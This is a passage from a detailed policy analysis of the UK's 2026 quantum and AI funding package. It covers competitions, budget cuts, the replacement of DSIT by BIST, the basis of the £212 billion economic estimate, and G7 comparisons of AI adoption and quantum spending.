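#### The £50 million second phase

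The first phase mattered most because Innovate UK's rules allowed only its winners to apply for the second. It ended on 31 March 2026, two weeks after Reeves and Kendall announced £205 million for sensing and navigation.

In October the government awarded £50 million to six British businesses to develop products from early tests. One of them, the Oxford spin-out Quantum Fabrix, received £6.8 million for the second phase of the project it began in the 2025 competition (Indaco, in *Physics spin-out receives government boost*). That is at least four and a half times the value of its first contract. The other five businesses share about £43 million.

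The £50 million is almost certainly for this second phase. It probably comes out of the £205 million, which would mean Innovate UK had effectively reserved about a quarter of the sensing money for 14 organisations it chose the previous summer. A sensor company that started preparing a bid after the March announcement was too late for that part.

This restriction makes sense because Innovate UK spent an average of about £1 million per project before deciding which ones deserved £8 million, so it risked much less on ideas that did not work. But the government announced the second awards almost seven months after the first contracts ended, and a small company without other funding could easily lose specialist engineers in that time.

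Quantum Fabrix also changed its aims between the phases. In 2025 it proposed a rugged clock for navigation, but it now plans to develop its atomic and vacuum technology for data centres and space. This may be a sensible response to what it learned about the market, but anyone checking what the sensing money achieved will need to compare the company's results with both its original proposal and its second-phase contract.

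### The other competitions for companies and universities

The rest of the sensing money Innovate UK has offered is in grants. Its *Scaling Supply Chains for Quantum Enabled Sensing and PNT* competition offered up to £32.8 million to groups of companies that make parts for quantum sensors and navigation systems. Each group could ask for £4 million to £6 million, so the money would fund five to eight projects. Based on similar competitions, Innovate UK estimated that about 20 per cent of applicants would succeed, which implies that it expected roughly 25 to 40 bids.

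That money comes from DSIT, which suggests that the department did keep some of the quantum money in its own budget. UKRI pays for a separate £14.3 million competition, described in Innovate UK's *Accelerating adoption of quantum enabled sensing and PNT* (2026), to help customers adopt the technology. The two competitions and the £50 million for product development add up to £97 million, just under half of the £205 million.

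The supply-chain projects must last at least 36 months and finish by 31 March 2030, when the settled budgets end, so they must start by 1 April 2027. Innovate UK planned to tell applicants the result on 9 September and let projects start from 1 November, which leaves five months for any delay.

For networking, Innovate UK offered £20 million in contracts of £1.5 million to £3 million. The winners must build a working part for a quantum network, show how it would fit into a complete system and test it. Innovate UK expected to award up to ten contracts, tell applicants on 22 July and start the projects on 1 September, but it does not appear to have published the winners. The competition accounts for 16 per cent of the £125 million for networking, so most of that money is still to come.

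The main computing competition outside ProQure is for companies that make parts of a quantum computer, such as control systems and the links between groups of qubits. According to Innovate UK's *Scaling performance of quantum computing hardware*, the competition offers up to £33 million in grants of £1 million to £3.5 million each. Innovate UK estimated that applicants had a 30 per cent chance of success and planned to notify them on 26 October. A company that could not build a whole machine for ProQure can still win a grant, and several of the competing machines might use its parts.

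Universities can apply to smaller competitions. EPSRC has £11.4 million for computing research and will cover 80 per cent of the cost of projects worth up to about £2.86 million, which is enough for five projects of the maximum size. UKRI's *Integration of AI/HPC with quantum computing* call is for projects that connect quantum computers to AI systems and supercomputers. EPSRC will pay up to £3 million for each, but the projects do not start until June 2027.

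### The skills centre and the testing money

EPSRC's competition for the commercialisation skills centre opened on 6 May 2026 and closed on 7 July, according to UKERC's *Centre for Quantum Commercialisation Skills* (2026). It offered between £10 million and £11.3 million to a single winner. UKRI promised £12 million in March and has not explained the difference.

The centre will not have a new building. Its job is to teach researchers across the country how to turn a discovery into a product or company. EPSRC's *Centre for Quantum Commercialisation Skills* requires it to run four activities:

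- placements that move people between universities and industry
- a fund for researchers to test whether anyone would buy what they have invented
- workshops where researchers and companies look for new uses of the technology
- free courses on subjects such as intellectual property and export controls.

The grant cannot pay for student fees, industry staff salaries or patent filing. Excluding patent filing is odd, because EPSRC wants the centre to produce more patents and spin-out companies. Researchers will have to get the money for filing from their universities or investors.

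One panel chose which bidders to interview. A second was due to interview them in October and recommend a winner, and the centre was due to open on 1 December (Boyle, Craig and Keys, *Centre for quantum commercialisation skills*, 2026). UKRI was still setting up the centre in mid-November, according to a summary in Good News For The UK's *UK marks a decade of quantum investment with new funding for commercialisation* (2026).

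The winner is probably the UK Quantum SuperConnector, though the evidence, while strong, is circumstantial. Three days later, *Hughes Hall Fellow to lead new UK Quantum SuperConnector* (Langford, 2026) announced that Aga Iwasiewicz-Wabnig of the University of Cambridge would co-direct the SuperConnector and run its Cambridge branch. The SuperConnector has the same purpose as the centre, and EPSRC had suggested that two co-directors lead the centre.

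DSIT also promised up to 100 paid internships in quantum companies through TechFirst, a government skills programme. It did not give a cost.

UKRI seems to have allocated the £20 million for testing quantum computers without an open competition, since it named the NQCC and Edinburgh's Quantum Software Lab as the recipients in March. There may be few other candidates, because the work requires access to many different machines. Elham Kashefi leads the Edinburgh lab and is also the NQCC's chief scientist.

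UKRI wants the two organisations to test the machines independently. But Kashefi described researchers working daily with the companies that build them, so that software "actively drives their design". Both jobs are useful, but a team that has helped to design a machine is not the best judge of it. Publishing the test methods and results would let outsiders check them. This matters because the NQCC's evidence will help officials choose between ProQure companies.

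### The £90 million for infrastructure

The government has been least clear about how it will award the £90 million for infrastructure. DSIT said in March that the money would "meet the scaling needs of industry", but did not name any facilities or say who would choose them. No competition since then has clearly drawn on this money, though DSIT's planned programme for testing quantum products may be funded from it.

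Frances Saunders warned in March that the money must be "targeted and sustained", and said that companies needed facilities they could use at scale and capital to expand manufacturing and the development of hardware and software. Her warning carries weight because DSIT had commissioned her working group's report, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Quantum Infrastructure Review* (2024), to find out what the industry would need over the next decade.

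The £90 million comes to £22.5 million a year over four years. The money would run out less than six years into the decade that the review covered. Equipment such as a chip fabrication line needs staff and maintenance long after a government has paid for it. DSIT printed Saunders's warning in its press release, but neither the department nor BIST appears to have answered her. An answer would need a list of facilities, a budget for running them and a decision about who pays after March 2030.

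## What budget cuts and the change of government did to the money

The government cut the budgets that fund the March package twice within eight months of the announcement, both times to pay for defence. Between the two cuts, Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT, the department responsible for most of the package. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have withdrawn any of the sums they promised in March, but they have not said how much of the savings will come from AI or quantum technology.

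### The defence plan of June 2026

Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, published the Defence Investment Plan in June. It raised planned defence spending by about 0.1 per cent of national income. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) calculated in its *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* that cuts to other departments' capital budgets, averaging £1.7 billion a year, would pay for about half of the increase.

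Every department had to give up at least 1 per cent of its capital budget, according to Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets* (2026). UK Defence Journal's *almost a third of defence boost rests on autumn budget* reported that officials described this as "1p in every £1". The 1 per cent cut raises £4 billion over four years, and the transport and energy departments are to find up to £2.7 billion more between them.

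The cut also applied to research and development. DSIT had to find £152 million, 1 per cent of its 2026-27 capital budget, starting about three months into the financial year.

Paxton, of the Institute for Government think tank, called across-the-board capital cuts to fund defence "bad fiscal policy". Cutting every department by the same percentage takes no account of which department's investments are most worthwhile. The government responded that the savings would come from lower-priority work and money it had not yet committed. Most of the four-year quantum money was uncommitted at the time, so this offers quantum companies little reassurance.

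Starmer also left about a third of the defence increase without funding. His successor's first Budget would have to find £4.7 billion.

### A new prime minister and a new department

Burnham took office on 20 July and scrapped DSIT the same day. Jonathan Reynolds returned as Business Secretary, with science added to the job. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the minister Ruth Anderson told the House of Lords that his enlarged department, BIST, had taken over UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit. She also confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion research budget for the year.

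*Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) summarises a September letter in which three Cabinet ministers gave more detail. BIST is responsible for quantum technology, semiconductors, robotics, and AI growth, investment and infrastructure, so Reynolds is responsible for all three pots of the March package. Chris McDonald succeeded Patrick Vallance as science minister and works under Reynolds. Kanishka Narayan is still the AI minister, but now works for both BIST and the prime minister's office.

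Responsibility for the AI money is more complicated. A new taskforce in the prime minister's office, chaired by Vallance, took over overall AI strategy. The unit that runs the Sovereign AI Fund had moved to BIST, but the Cabinet Office published the fund's two November investments. The internships in quantum companies may also have left Reynolds's control, because the culture department is now responsible for digital skills.

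According to the government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, BIST also gained the Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers for risks to national security. The department that pays quantum companies to develop their machines will therefore also handle the checks if a foreign buyer wants to buy one of those companies.

The parliamentary committee that oversees BIST now leads scrutiny of these budgets. The old science committee, still chaired by Chi Onwurah, officially covers only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). It has continued to question ministers about research funding anyway.

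#### Does the reorganisation matter for the money?

Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that breaking up a department can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and creates uncertainty for the companies and researchers it funds. DSIT had only just recovered from being created in 2023. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, predicted months of lost time and "a period of policy flux".

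George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, welcomed the end of DSIT because he thought it had concentrated on AI at the expense of other technologies. If he is right, quantum could do better in a department with a broader view of industry. The Quantum Insider's *UK Government Puts AI at Cabinet Level as DSIT Is Dissolved* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that quantum could do worse, because AI gained a minister who attends Cabinet while quantum lost its dedicated department.

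The criticism that responsibilities are now scattered applies more to AI than to quantum. Burnham divided AI policy among several departments, but quantum policy and UKRI moved together to BIST. Quantum is more likely to suffer from delay. The first ProQure awards came late, and Innovate UK had planned to choose the winners just after the reorganisation began. Officials do not appear to have explained the delay, so the reorganisation is only a possible cause.

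### The October Budget and the second cut

Reynolds told the Commons in mid-October that "an element of funding for the defence package" had to come from the former DSIT budget. It was not clear whether he meant the June cut or a new one. On 28 October John Healey, the new Chancellor, announced a further cut of 1 per cent to departments' capital budgets in each year from 2027-28 to 2029-30, which raises £3 billion towards the missing £4.7 billion.

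Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, took BIST's capital budget of £62 billion over four years from the Budget's annex and estimated that the two cuts would cost the department around £1 billion. If BIST spends the same amount each year, the calculation is:

1% of £62 billion over four years = £620 million

1% of £46.5 billion over the last three years = £465 million

Total = £1,085 million, or 1.75% of the budget

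The £62 billion is provisional because departments were still negotiating over parts of DSIT. The Treasury may already have deducted the cuts from that figure, but this would change the result by only about £20 million.

If BIST cut every programme by the same percentage, £1 billion of quantum funding would fall by £17.5 million. The exact figure would be slightly higher, because UKRI plans to spend more of the money in the years when both cuts apply.

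| Year | UKRI's planned quantum spending | Combined cut | Loss if the cut is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 | £169 million | 1% | £1.7 million |
| 2027-28 | £249 million | 2% | £5.0 million |
| 2028-29 | £297 million | 2% | £5.9 million |
| 2029-30 | £298 million | 2% | £6.0 million |
| Four years | £1,013 million | – | £18.6 million |

These figures are illustrative because BIST had not published how it would distribute the cuts. A loss of £18.6 million would be more than the extra £13.8 million that ministers gave the research hubs in March, but would be only a quarter of one full-size ProQure contract in phase 2.

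UKRI could lose more than its proportional share. It made up 61 per cent of DSIT's capital budget in 2026-27, and another 14 per cent went on contributions to EU programmes, which Britain cannot easily reduce on its own. If UKRI had to absorb BIST's whole £1,085 million cut and spread it evenly, its budget would fall by 2.8 per cent and quantum would lose about £28 million.

The government told departments to find efficiencies and to cancel or delay lower-priority programmes, rather than to spread the cuts evenly. Quantum technology could therefore lose nothing or a whole funding competition. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK budget 2026*, Alicia Greated, who runs the Campaign for Science and Engineering, feared that departments would treat research as more expendable than large building projects. She welcomed the lack of major changes to the structure of research spending.

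The AI fund had more money after the Budget. A proportional cut to its £500 million would be about £9 million, far less than the top-up of at least £60 million that Healey had promised days earlier.

### The £1 billion for "big bets"

Burnham made a separate change to UKRI's budget in October, when he promised £1 billion for world-leading clusters, places where companies and researchers in the same field work close together. The Treasury called this plan "UKRI big bets" in the Budget. The £1 billion is not additional money and is unrelated to either of the £1 billion sums for quantum.

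Salmon (2026) reports in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?* that McDonald told the science committee on 21 October that the money would come from a "reprioritisation of activity within UKRI". McDonald ruled out taking it from discovery research, which scientists propose themselves. That leaves UKRI's funds for government priorities and for innovative companies, and those two funds contain all of its £1,013 million for quantum technologies.

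So far quantum has neither gained nor lost. It has a good chance of qualifying, because the government wants the clusters to match the sectors in its Industrial Strategy, one of which includes quantum computing. The Oxford area, which has the NQCC and several quantum companies, is an obvious candidate. But UKRI could meet the target by relabelling money it already planned to spend there. Coe expects some of this, and a quantum "big bet" funded that way would not increase the quantum budget.

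The plan is more likely to change where the quantum money goes. UKRI will control the £1 billion centrally and work with local areas, without giving priority to places with elected mayors. McDonald accepted that some places would find their cluster was not nationally or internationally significant. A quantum company far from any chosen cluster could therefore find it harder to win funding, even if UKRI's total for quantum stays the same.

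### How firm each pot is

| Pot | Stage by early December 2026 | What could still reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund, £500 million before the top-up | At least seven share purchases announced; the rest mostly allocated | Cuts to money the fund has not yet committed |
| First ProQure contracts, over £140 million | Announced; at least two companies say they have contracts | Failed contract talks, missed milestones or a change of government policy |
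| Other quantum money to March 2030, about £870 million | Allocated; companies and universities have won only a small part | Defence savings, the "big bets" plan or moves between years |
| Buying quantum computers, up to £1 billion | Announced | The next Spending Review, a new government or machines that do not work |

Money in signed contracts is the safest, since the government would have to break an agreement to get it back. But even ProQure's competition rules let Innovate UK withdraw funding if the government's commitment ends, so a company could lose its funding even if it met every target. A company that has signed would need to check its contract for a similar clause.

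Money that has been allocated but not committed is less secure. About £665 million of the four-year quantum money is not yet tied to a competition or award, and it has to fund the second phase of ProQure, most of the networking programme and the infrastructure. If BIST looks for savings, it can cut these more easily than contracts with named companies. UKRI also plans to spend most of its quantum money in the last two years, which gives ministers more time to change their minds.

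The purchase is the least secure part of the package, although the defence cuts do not affect it because they only cover budgets up to March 2030. Cancelling it would save nothing before then, so ministers can keep promising it without spending anything on it until that date. The first serious test will be the Spending Review expected in 2027, if it sets capital budgets for the years after March 2030. Andrew Morris, the president of the Academy of Medical Sciences, expects that review to be tight.

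The public finances support his view. The Treasury reported in the Budget document that debt interest would cost an average of £14 billion a year more than the official forecasters had expected in the spring. It also left itself a margin of £15 billion against its borrowing rule in 2029-30, and a worse forecast could easily reduce that margin. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, so the ministers who have to pay for the computers may belong to a different party from those who promised them.

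#### Continuity so far

Burnham's ministers have nevertheless kept the policy. When Reynolds's department made the December awards, after both cuts, it repeated the promise of up to £1 billion to buy quantum computers. Reynolds has also tied the awards to his own industrial plans, which gives him a political reason to continue. DSIT (2026) restated the purchase plan in its last annual accounts, but this is weaker evidence because it published them six days before Burnham took office.

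The awards are stronger evidence for the development programme than for the purchase, because Reynolds paid for them from a budget that already exists.

### Where to follow the money

The cuts and the reorganisation will make the money harder to trace, because DSIT's figures stop and BIST's cover a different set of activities. These documents allow a reader to check what happens next:

- **Estimates.** HM Treasury's *Main Supply Estimates 2026 to 2027* gives the budgets that departments started the year with. The Supplementary Estimates, due in February 2027, should show the transfer to BIST and the first defence cut.
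- **UKRI's budget allocations.** If a revised edition puts quantum technologies below £1,013 million for the four years, quantum has lost money. A higher figure might only mean that UKRI has reclassified other work.
- **Annual accounts.** DSIT's final accounts end on 31 March 2026, the day before the four-year quantum budget began. The first accounts that can show spending from it are those of BIST and UKRI for 2026-27, probably in the summer of 2027.
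- **The Treasury's spending record.** HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* shows what departments have actually spent. Its categories are too broad to isolate quantum technology, but later editions will show whether BIST spent its capital budget.
- **Committee evidence.** UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) page holds the ministers' September letter and transcripts of evidence on the end of DSIT.
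- **The next Spending Review.** A line for quantum computers after March 2030 would move the purchase from announced to allocated. A tender notice with a price and a performance standard would be the next step towards a contract.

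## What the money is expected to produce

The UK government wrote in its March release that quantum technology could raise productivity by 7 per cent over two decades, create more than 100,000 jobs and have an economic impact of £212 billion. These figures come from a study of quantum computing in general, published 13 months before the announcement, and are not a forecast of what the £2 billion will achieve.

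### The study behind the £212 billion

DSIT did not name the study, but Kendall told Parliament the same day that the estimates came from Oxford Economics, a consultancy. She gave them as "up to" 7 per cent and "up to" £212 billion, but DSIT left out the "up to". Two companies that build quantum computers, IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits (OQC), commissioned the work, according to Oxford Economics' *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* (2025). OQC has since become one of the eleven ProQure winners. Both companies stood to gain from the main conclusion, that the industry needs more government support, though the numbers may still be right.

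Oxford Economics compared how fast industries would grow with and without quantum computers. It expected drug companies, for example, to grow by 4.5 per cent a year with them and 3.0 per cent without. IBM's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025) gives the results for two scenarios, which differ in when the computers become commercially useful.

| Year | Extra GDP if useful from 2035 | Extra GDP if useful from 2029 |
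|---|---|---|
| 2035 | £23 billion (1%) | £95 billion (5%) |
| 2040 | £98 billion (4%) | £200 billion (8%) |
| 2045 | £212 billion (7%) | £239 billion (8%) |
| 2050 | £284 billion (8%) | £285 billion (8%) |

The government chose the 2045 figure from the slower, more cautious scenario, but even that scenario assumes quantum computers will be commercially useful within nine years of the announcement.

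Almost all of the £212 billion gain would come from industries that use quantum computers. Oxford Economics expected the quantum computing industry itself to contribute between £1.7 billion and £3.8 billion in 2045, less than 2 per cent of the total. A British drug company could get much of its share by renting time on an American quantum computer. The study covers only computing, while the package also includes £330 million for networking, sensing and navigation.

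The jobs figure counts jobs that the quantum sector supports, excluding those at businesses that buy its technology. In the most optimistic scenario, it rises from 5,100 in 2023 to 126,100 in 2045. About a quarter of the 2045 jobs would be in the sector itself, and the rest would be at its suppliers and in businesses where its workers spend their wages. The figure is probably gross, because IBM mentions no deduction for people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, or for jobs that firms cut as they become more productive.

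DSIT nevertheless wrote that the 7 per cent rise in productivity would create the jobs "in the process". In June, a cross-party parliamentary group more sensibly paired the jobs with a contribution to GDP. The Quantum Insider's *UK Risks Repeating Semiconductor and AI Mistakes Unless Government Acts Now* (2026) reports that the group's paper gave figures of 148,000 jobs in 2055 and about £12.9 billion.

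### Why £212 billion divided by £2 billion is not a return

Dividing £212 billion by £2 billion gives £106 for every £1, but the £212 billion is the extra output of a single year, 2045. That output also depends on private investment and on what firms pay to use the machines, neither of which is included in the £2 billion.

The larger problem with calculating a rate of return is that Oxford Economics compared a Britain that has quantum computers with one that does not, rather than Britain with and without the package. Without the package, British firms could still use quantum computers built elsewhere.

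Suppose quantum computers would add £208 billion in 2045 without the package and £212 billion with it. The package would then account for £4 billion of that year's output. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, that is worth about half as much in 2026:

£4 billion ÷ 1.035<sup>19</sup> = £2.1 billion

The £4 billion is invented, because the government does not appear to have published an estimate of the difference its money will make.

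The most plausible way for the money to produce a large return is by making useful quantum computers available sooner. In the study, having them in 2029 instead of 2035 is worth an extra £102 billion in 2040 alone, although the advantage has almost disappeared by 2050. But the government plans to buy its computers after 2030, too late to bring about the 2029 scenario, and companies and governments abroad will also influence when useful machines arrive.

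DSIT has a more modest general estimate. In her December 2025 letter to the Commons science committee, Kendall wrote that each £1 of public civil research brings £8 of net economic benefit in the long run. At that rate, the four-year quantum budget would produce about £8 billion. The estimate is an average for all civil research, so the return on quantum could be much higher or lower, and it does not measure the return on buying machines.

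### The fastest AI adoption in the G7

The government's main aim for AI is to rank as the "fastest" adopter, which could mean that the largest share of people or firms use AI, or that use is growing most quickly. In April, Baroness Lloyd, a government whip in the House of Lords, described the aim as "the leading adopter". Lloyd (2026) explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that DSIT planned to track progress with national and international surveys, adjusting them where necessary to make countries comparable. She did not name a main measure or a deadline.

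Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) is the broadest comparison. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, using data from Microsoft's own products adjusted for differences such as internet access.

| G7 country | Share using generative AI, January to March 2026 | Change since the second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 47.8% | +3.8 points |
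| United Kingdom | 42.2% | +3.3 points |
| Canada | 37.3% | +2.3 points |
| United States | 31.3% | +3.0 points |
| Germany | 31.1% | +2.5 points |
| Italy | 30.2% | +2.4 points |
| Japan | 22.5% | +3.4 points |

Britain ranked second for use and third for growth, and its gap with France widened from 5.1 to 5.6 points. France reached 49.6 per cent in the next quarter (Rakt, *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA*, 2026). The largest rise in any country that quarter was South Korea's 3.5 points (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). Britain can therefore have reached 45.7 per cent at most, still behind France.

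The order of countries is different for AI use at work. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February. They found that 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 36 per cent in Britain and 26 per cent in Italy. Britain had the highest rate of the six European countries, including France. The survey did not cover Canada or Japan, so it does not give a full G7 ranking.

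Business surveys are even harder to compare. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35 per cent of British businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from 12 per cent in late 2023. It also cites a survey of senior executives that put the figure at 71 per cent for Britain and 78 per cent for the United States. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, from Canada's industry ministry, gives rates of AI use among smaller British firms that range from 8 to 26 per cent, depending on the survey.

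A high adoption rate can also include many firms that use AI only lightly. Only 10 per cent of the AI-using businesses in the ONS survey described their use as extensive, and the average number of AI technologies per business had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. A government could top a G7 adoption table by persuading more firms to try a chatbot, with little effect on productivity.

In June, the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) described British businesses' rate of AI adoption as "comparable" with the rates in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium.

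#### What the June summit added

At the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June, the government announced the first money aimed directly at adoption, with schemes worth over £200 million in total. The largest is a £100 million fund run by Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme. British AI companies can apply jointly with businesses that want to use their products for grants to test AI tools in live operations. Another £20 million supports an alliance of employers, unions and training providers that will work on entry-level jobs. The government also promised £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, an area set aside for data centres, to help local firms adopt AI and train their workers (*Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*).

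Eight industry figures, whom the government calls AI Champions, drew up plans for their sectors. Ministers also set up a service to advise on how existing rules apply to AI, starting with legal services. They named the economist Simon Johnson chair of a new AI Economics Institute. Large businesses have agreed to share data with the institute, so it could help settle how to measure AI adoption.

None of this was in the March package, so the £200 million is separate from the £2.5 billion.

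#### How the March money is supposed to help

The March package funds companies, machines, research, skills and facilities. It includes no programme to help ordinary firms, such as accountancy practices or furniture makers, start using AI. The closest is the Sovereign AI Fund's competition for public services, but its customers are government bodies.

At the summit, Reeves said that rapid adoption depends on "the right infrastructure, strong British firms" and a plan for managing the change. In this account, public investment and computing help British companies develop AI products, and government contracts help them reach the market. Other businesses then have more products to choose from, possibly better suited to British rules and customers.

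Each step is plausible, but British firms do not need British suppliers to adopt AI. The ONS found that businesses in many industries most often use free software. A government document from June cites government research which found that 71 per cent of firms had trouble identifying uses for AI and 60 per cent lacked skills. More British start-ups would do little about either problem. The same document argues that most of the benefits of earlier technologies went to those who adopted them best rather than to those who developed them. This argument supports the June schemes more than the March package.

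In *Can the UK achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7*, Fernandes (2026) thinks Britain can reach the target, but only if the government treats adoption as a process that has to spread through the whole economy, not as "a narrow exercise in technological investment". The £500 million fund is better judged on whether it builds successful companies.

Reeves also quoted an OECD estimate that AI could add up to £140 billion to annual output by 2035, but her government's document gave the same sum for 2030. Both estimates are for AI use across the economy, so neither is a forecast of what the fund will produce.

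### How officials will judge success

The Commons science committee had asked Kendall how she would measure global leadership in AI and quantum. In her December letter, she listed general indicators, including business research spending, investment flows, university spin-outs, patents, productivity and job creation. She said each action in the government's plans for digital technologies and life sciences would have one accountable owner, with metrics and headline targets.

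She gave detailed examples for life sciences, such as the number of companies worth more than £10 billion, but no equivalent for quantum or AI companies. The committee had also asked how DSIT would measure private investment linked to public AI money, and her example was a general research programme meant to attract £1.5 billion of private money for £500 million of public money. For AI in government, she promised to track "the extent of responsible AI adoption" without saying how.

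BIST does not appear to have said whether it has kept these measures. Some of the reporting Kendall relied on, including the annual report and strategic plan, came from DSIT, which no longer exists.

The 2023 quantum strategy set firmer goals, which outsiders can check long before 2045. It aimed for Britain to win 15 per cent of the world quantum market and 15 per cent of global private investment in quantum companies by 2033. A rising share of investment would not prove that public money had caused the increase. For research, the UK government's *Quantum strategy technical annexes* provide a baseline, ranking Britain third for quality and impact among the ten countries that publish the most.

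### Spending in other countries

Germany has a comparable general programme, a 2023 action plan that set aside about €2.2 billion (£1.9 billion) in federal ministry funding for quantum technologies from 2023 to 2026, or roughly £475 million a year. Britain's plans since 2023 average about £250 million a year. Germany's economy is about a third larger than Britain's, which explains only part of the difference. Both figures are for planned spending, and actual spending may have been lower.

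France and Australia are closer comparisons for ProQure, because both have paid companies to develop large quantum computers.

| Country | Public money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| France, from 2024 | Up to €500 million (£430 million) | Five companies compete to develop two prototype quantum computers by 2032 |
| Australia, from 2024 | A$940 million (£490 million) in shares, grants and loans | One company, PsiQuantum, builds a large machine in Brisbane |
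| Britain, from 2026 | Over £140 million, then up to £75 million per company | Eleven companies build prototypes, and some go on to build complete machines |
| Britain, after 2030 | Up to £1 billion | The government buys large quantum computers |

If two or three companies win full-size second-phase contracts, Britain will spend £290 million to £365 million on development, less than France's maximum. Only the purchase would put Britain clearly ahead. Australia's sum is not directly comparable, because the government could get some of its loans and investment back.

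Oxford Economics' *Quantum Computing could boost UK productivity and GDP growth* (2025) suggested a larger gap, putting British government funding for quantum hardware at less than a tenth of that in "peer nations". IBM's release on the same study compared funding per company, which is a very different measure because Australia has given so much to one firm. Both predate ProQure. A company that wins the maximum in both British phases will receive £89 million, about the same as an equal share of the French money.

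#### Is Britain the first country to commit?

The government made several different claims on 17 March about Britain being first in quantum computing. In the headline of its announcement, DSIT called Britain the "first country in the world to roll out Quantum computers at scale", which is a prediction. In the text, it wrote that Britain "aims to become" the first to commit to making and deploying them, and then that Britain was already the first to commit to an "advanced procurement". Kendall was more careful about the benefits, telling Parliament that Britain could be "one of the first countries" to enjoy them.

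The broad version of the claim is wrong, because Australia committed public money to a large, error-corrected quantum computer almost two years earlier, with a named company, a city and a target date of 2029. France had also started its staged competition by then.

The narrow version of the claim may well be true, because the French and Australian programmes pay for development, while Britain has said it will buy large machines for national use. But the purchase has no settled budget, so the claim depends on what counts as a commitment. The number of machines is also unknown, which makes "at scale" doubtful.
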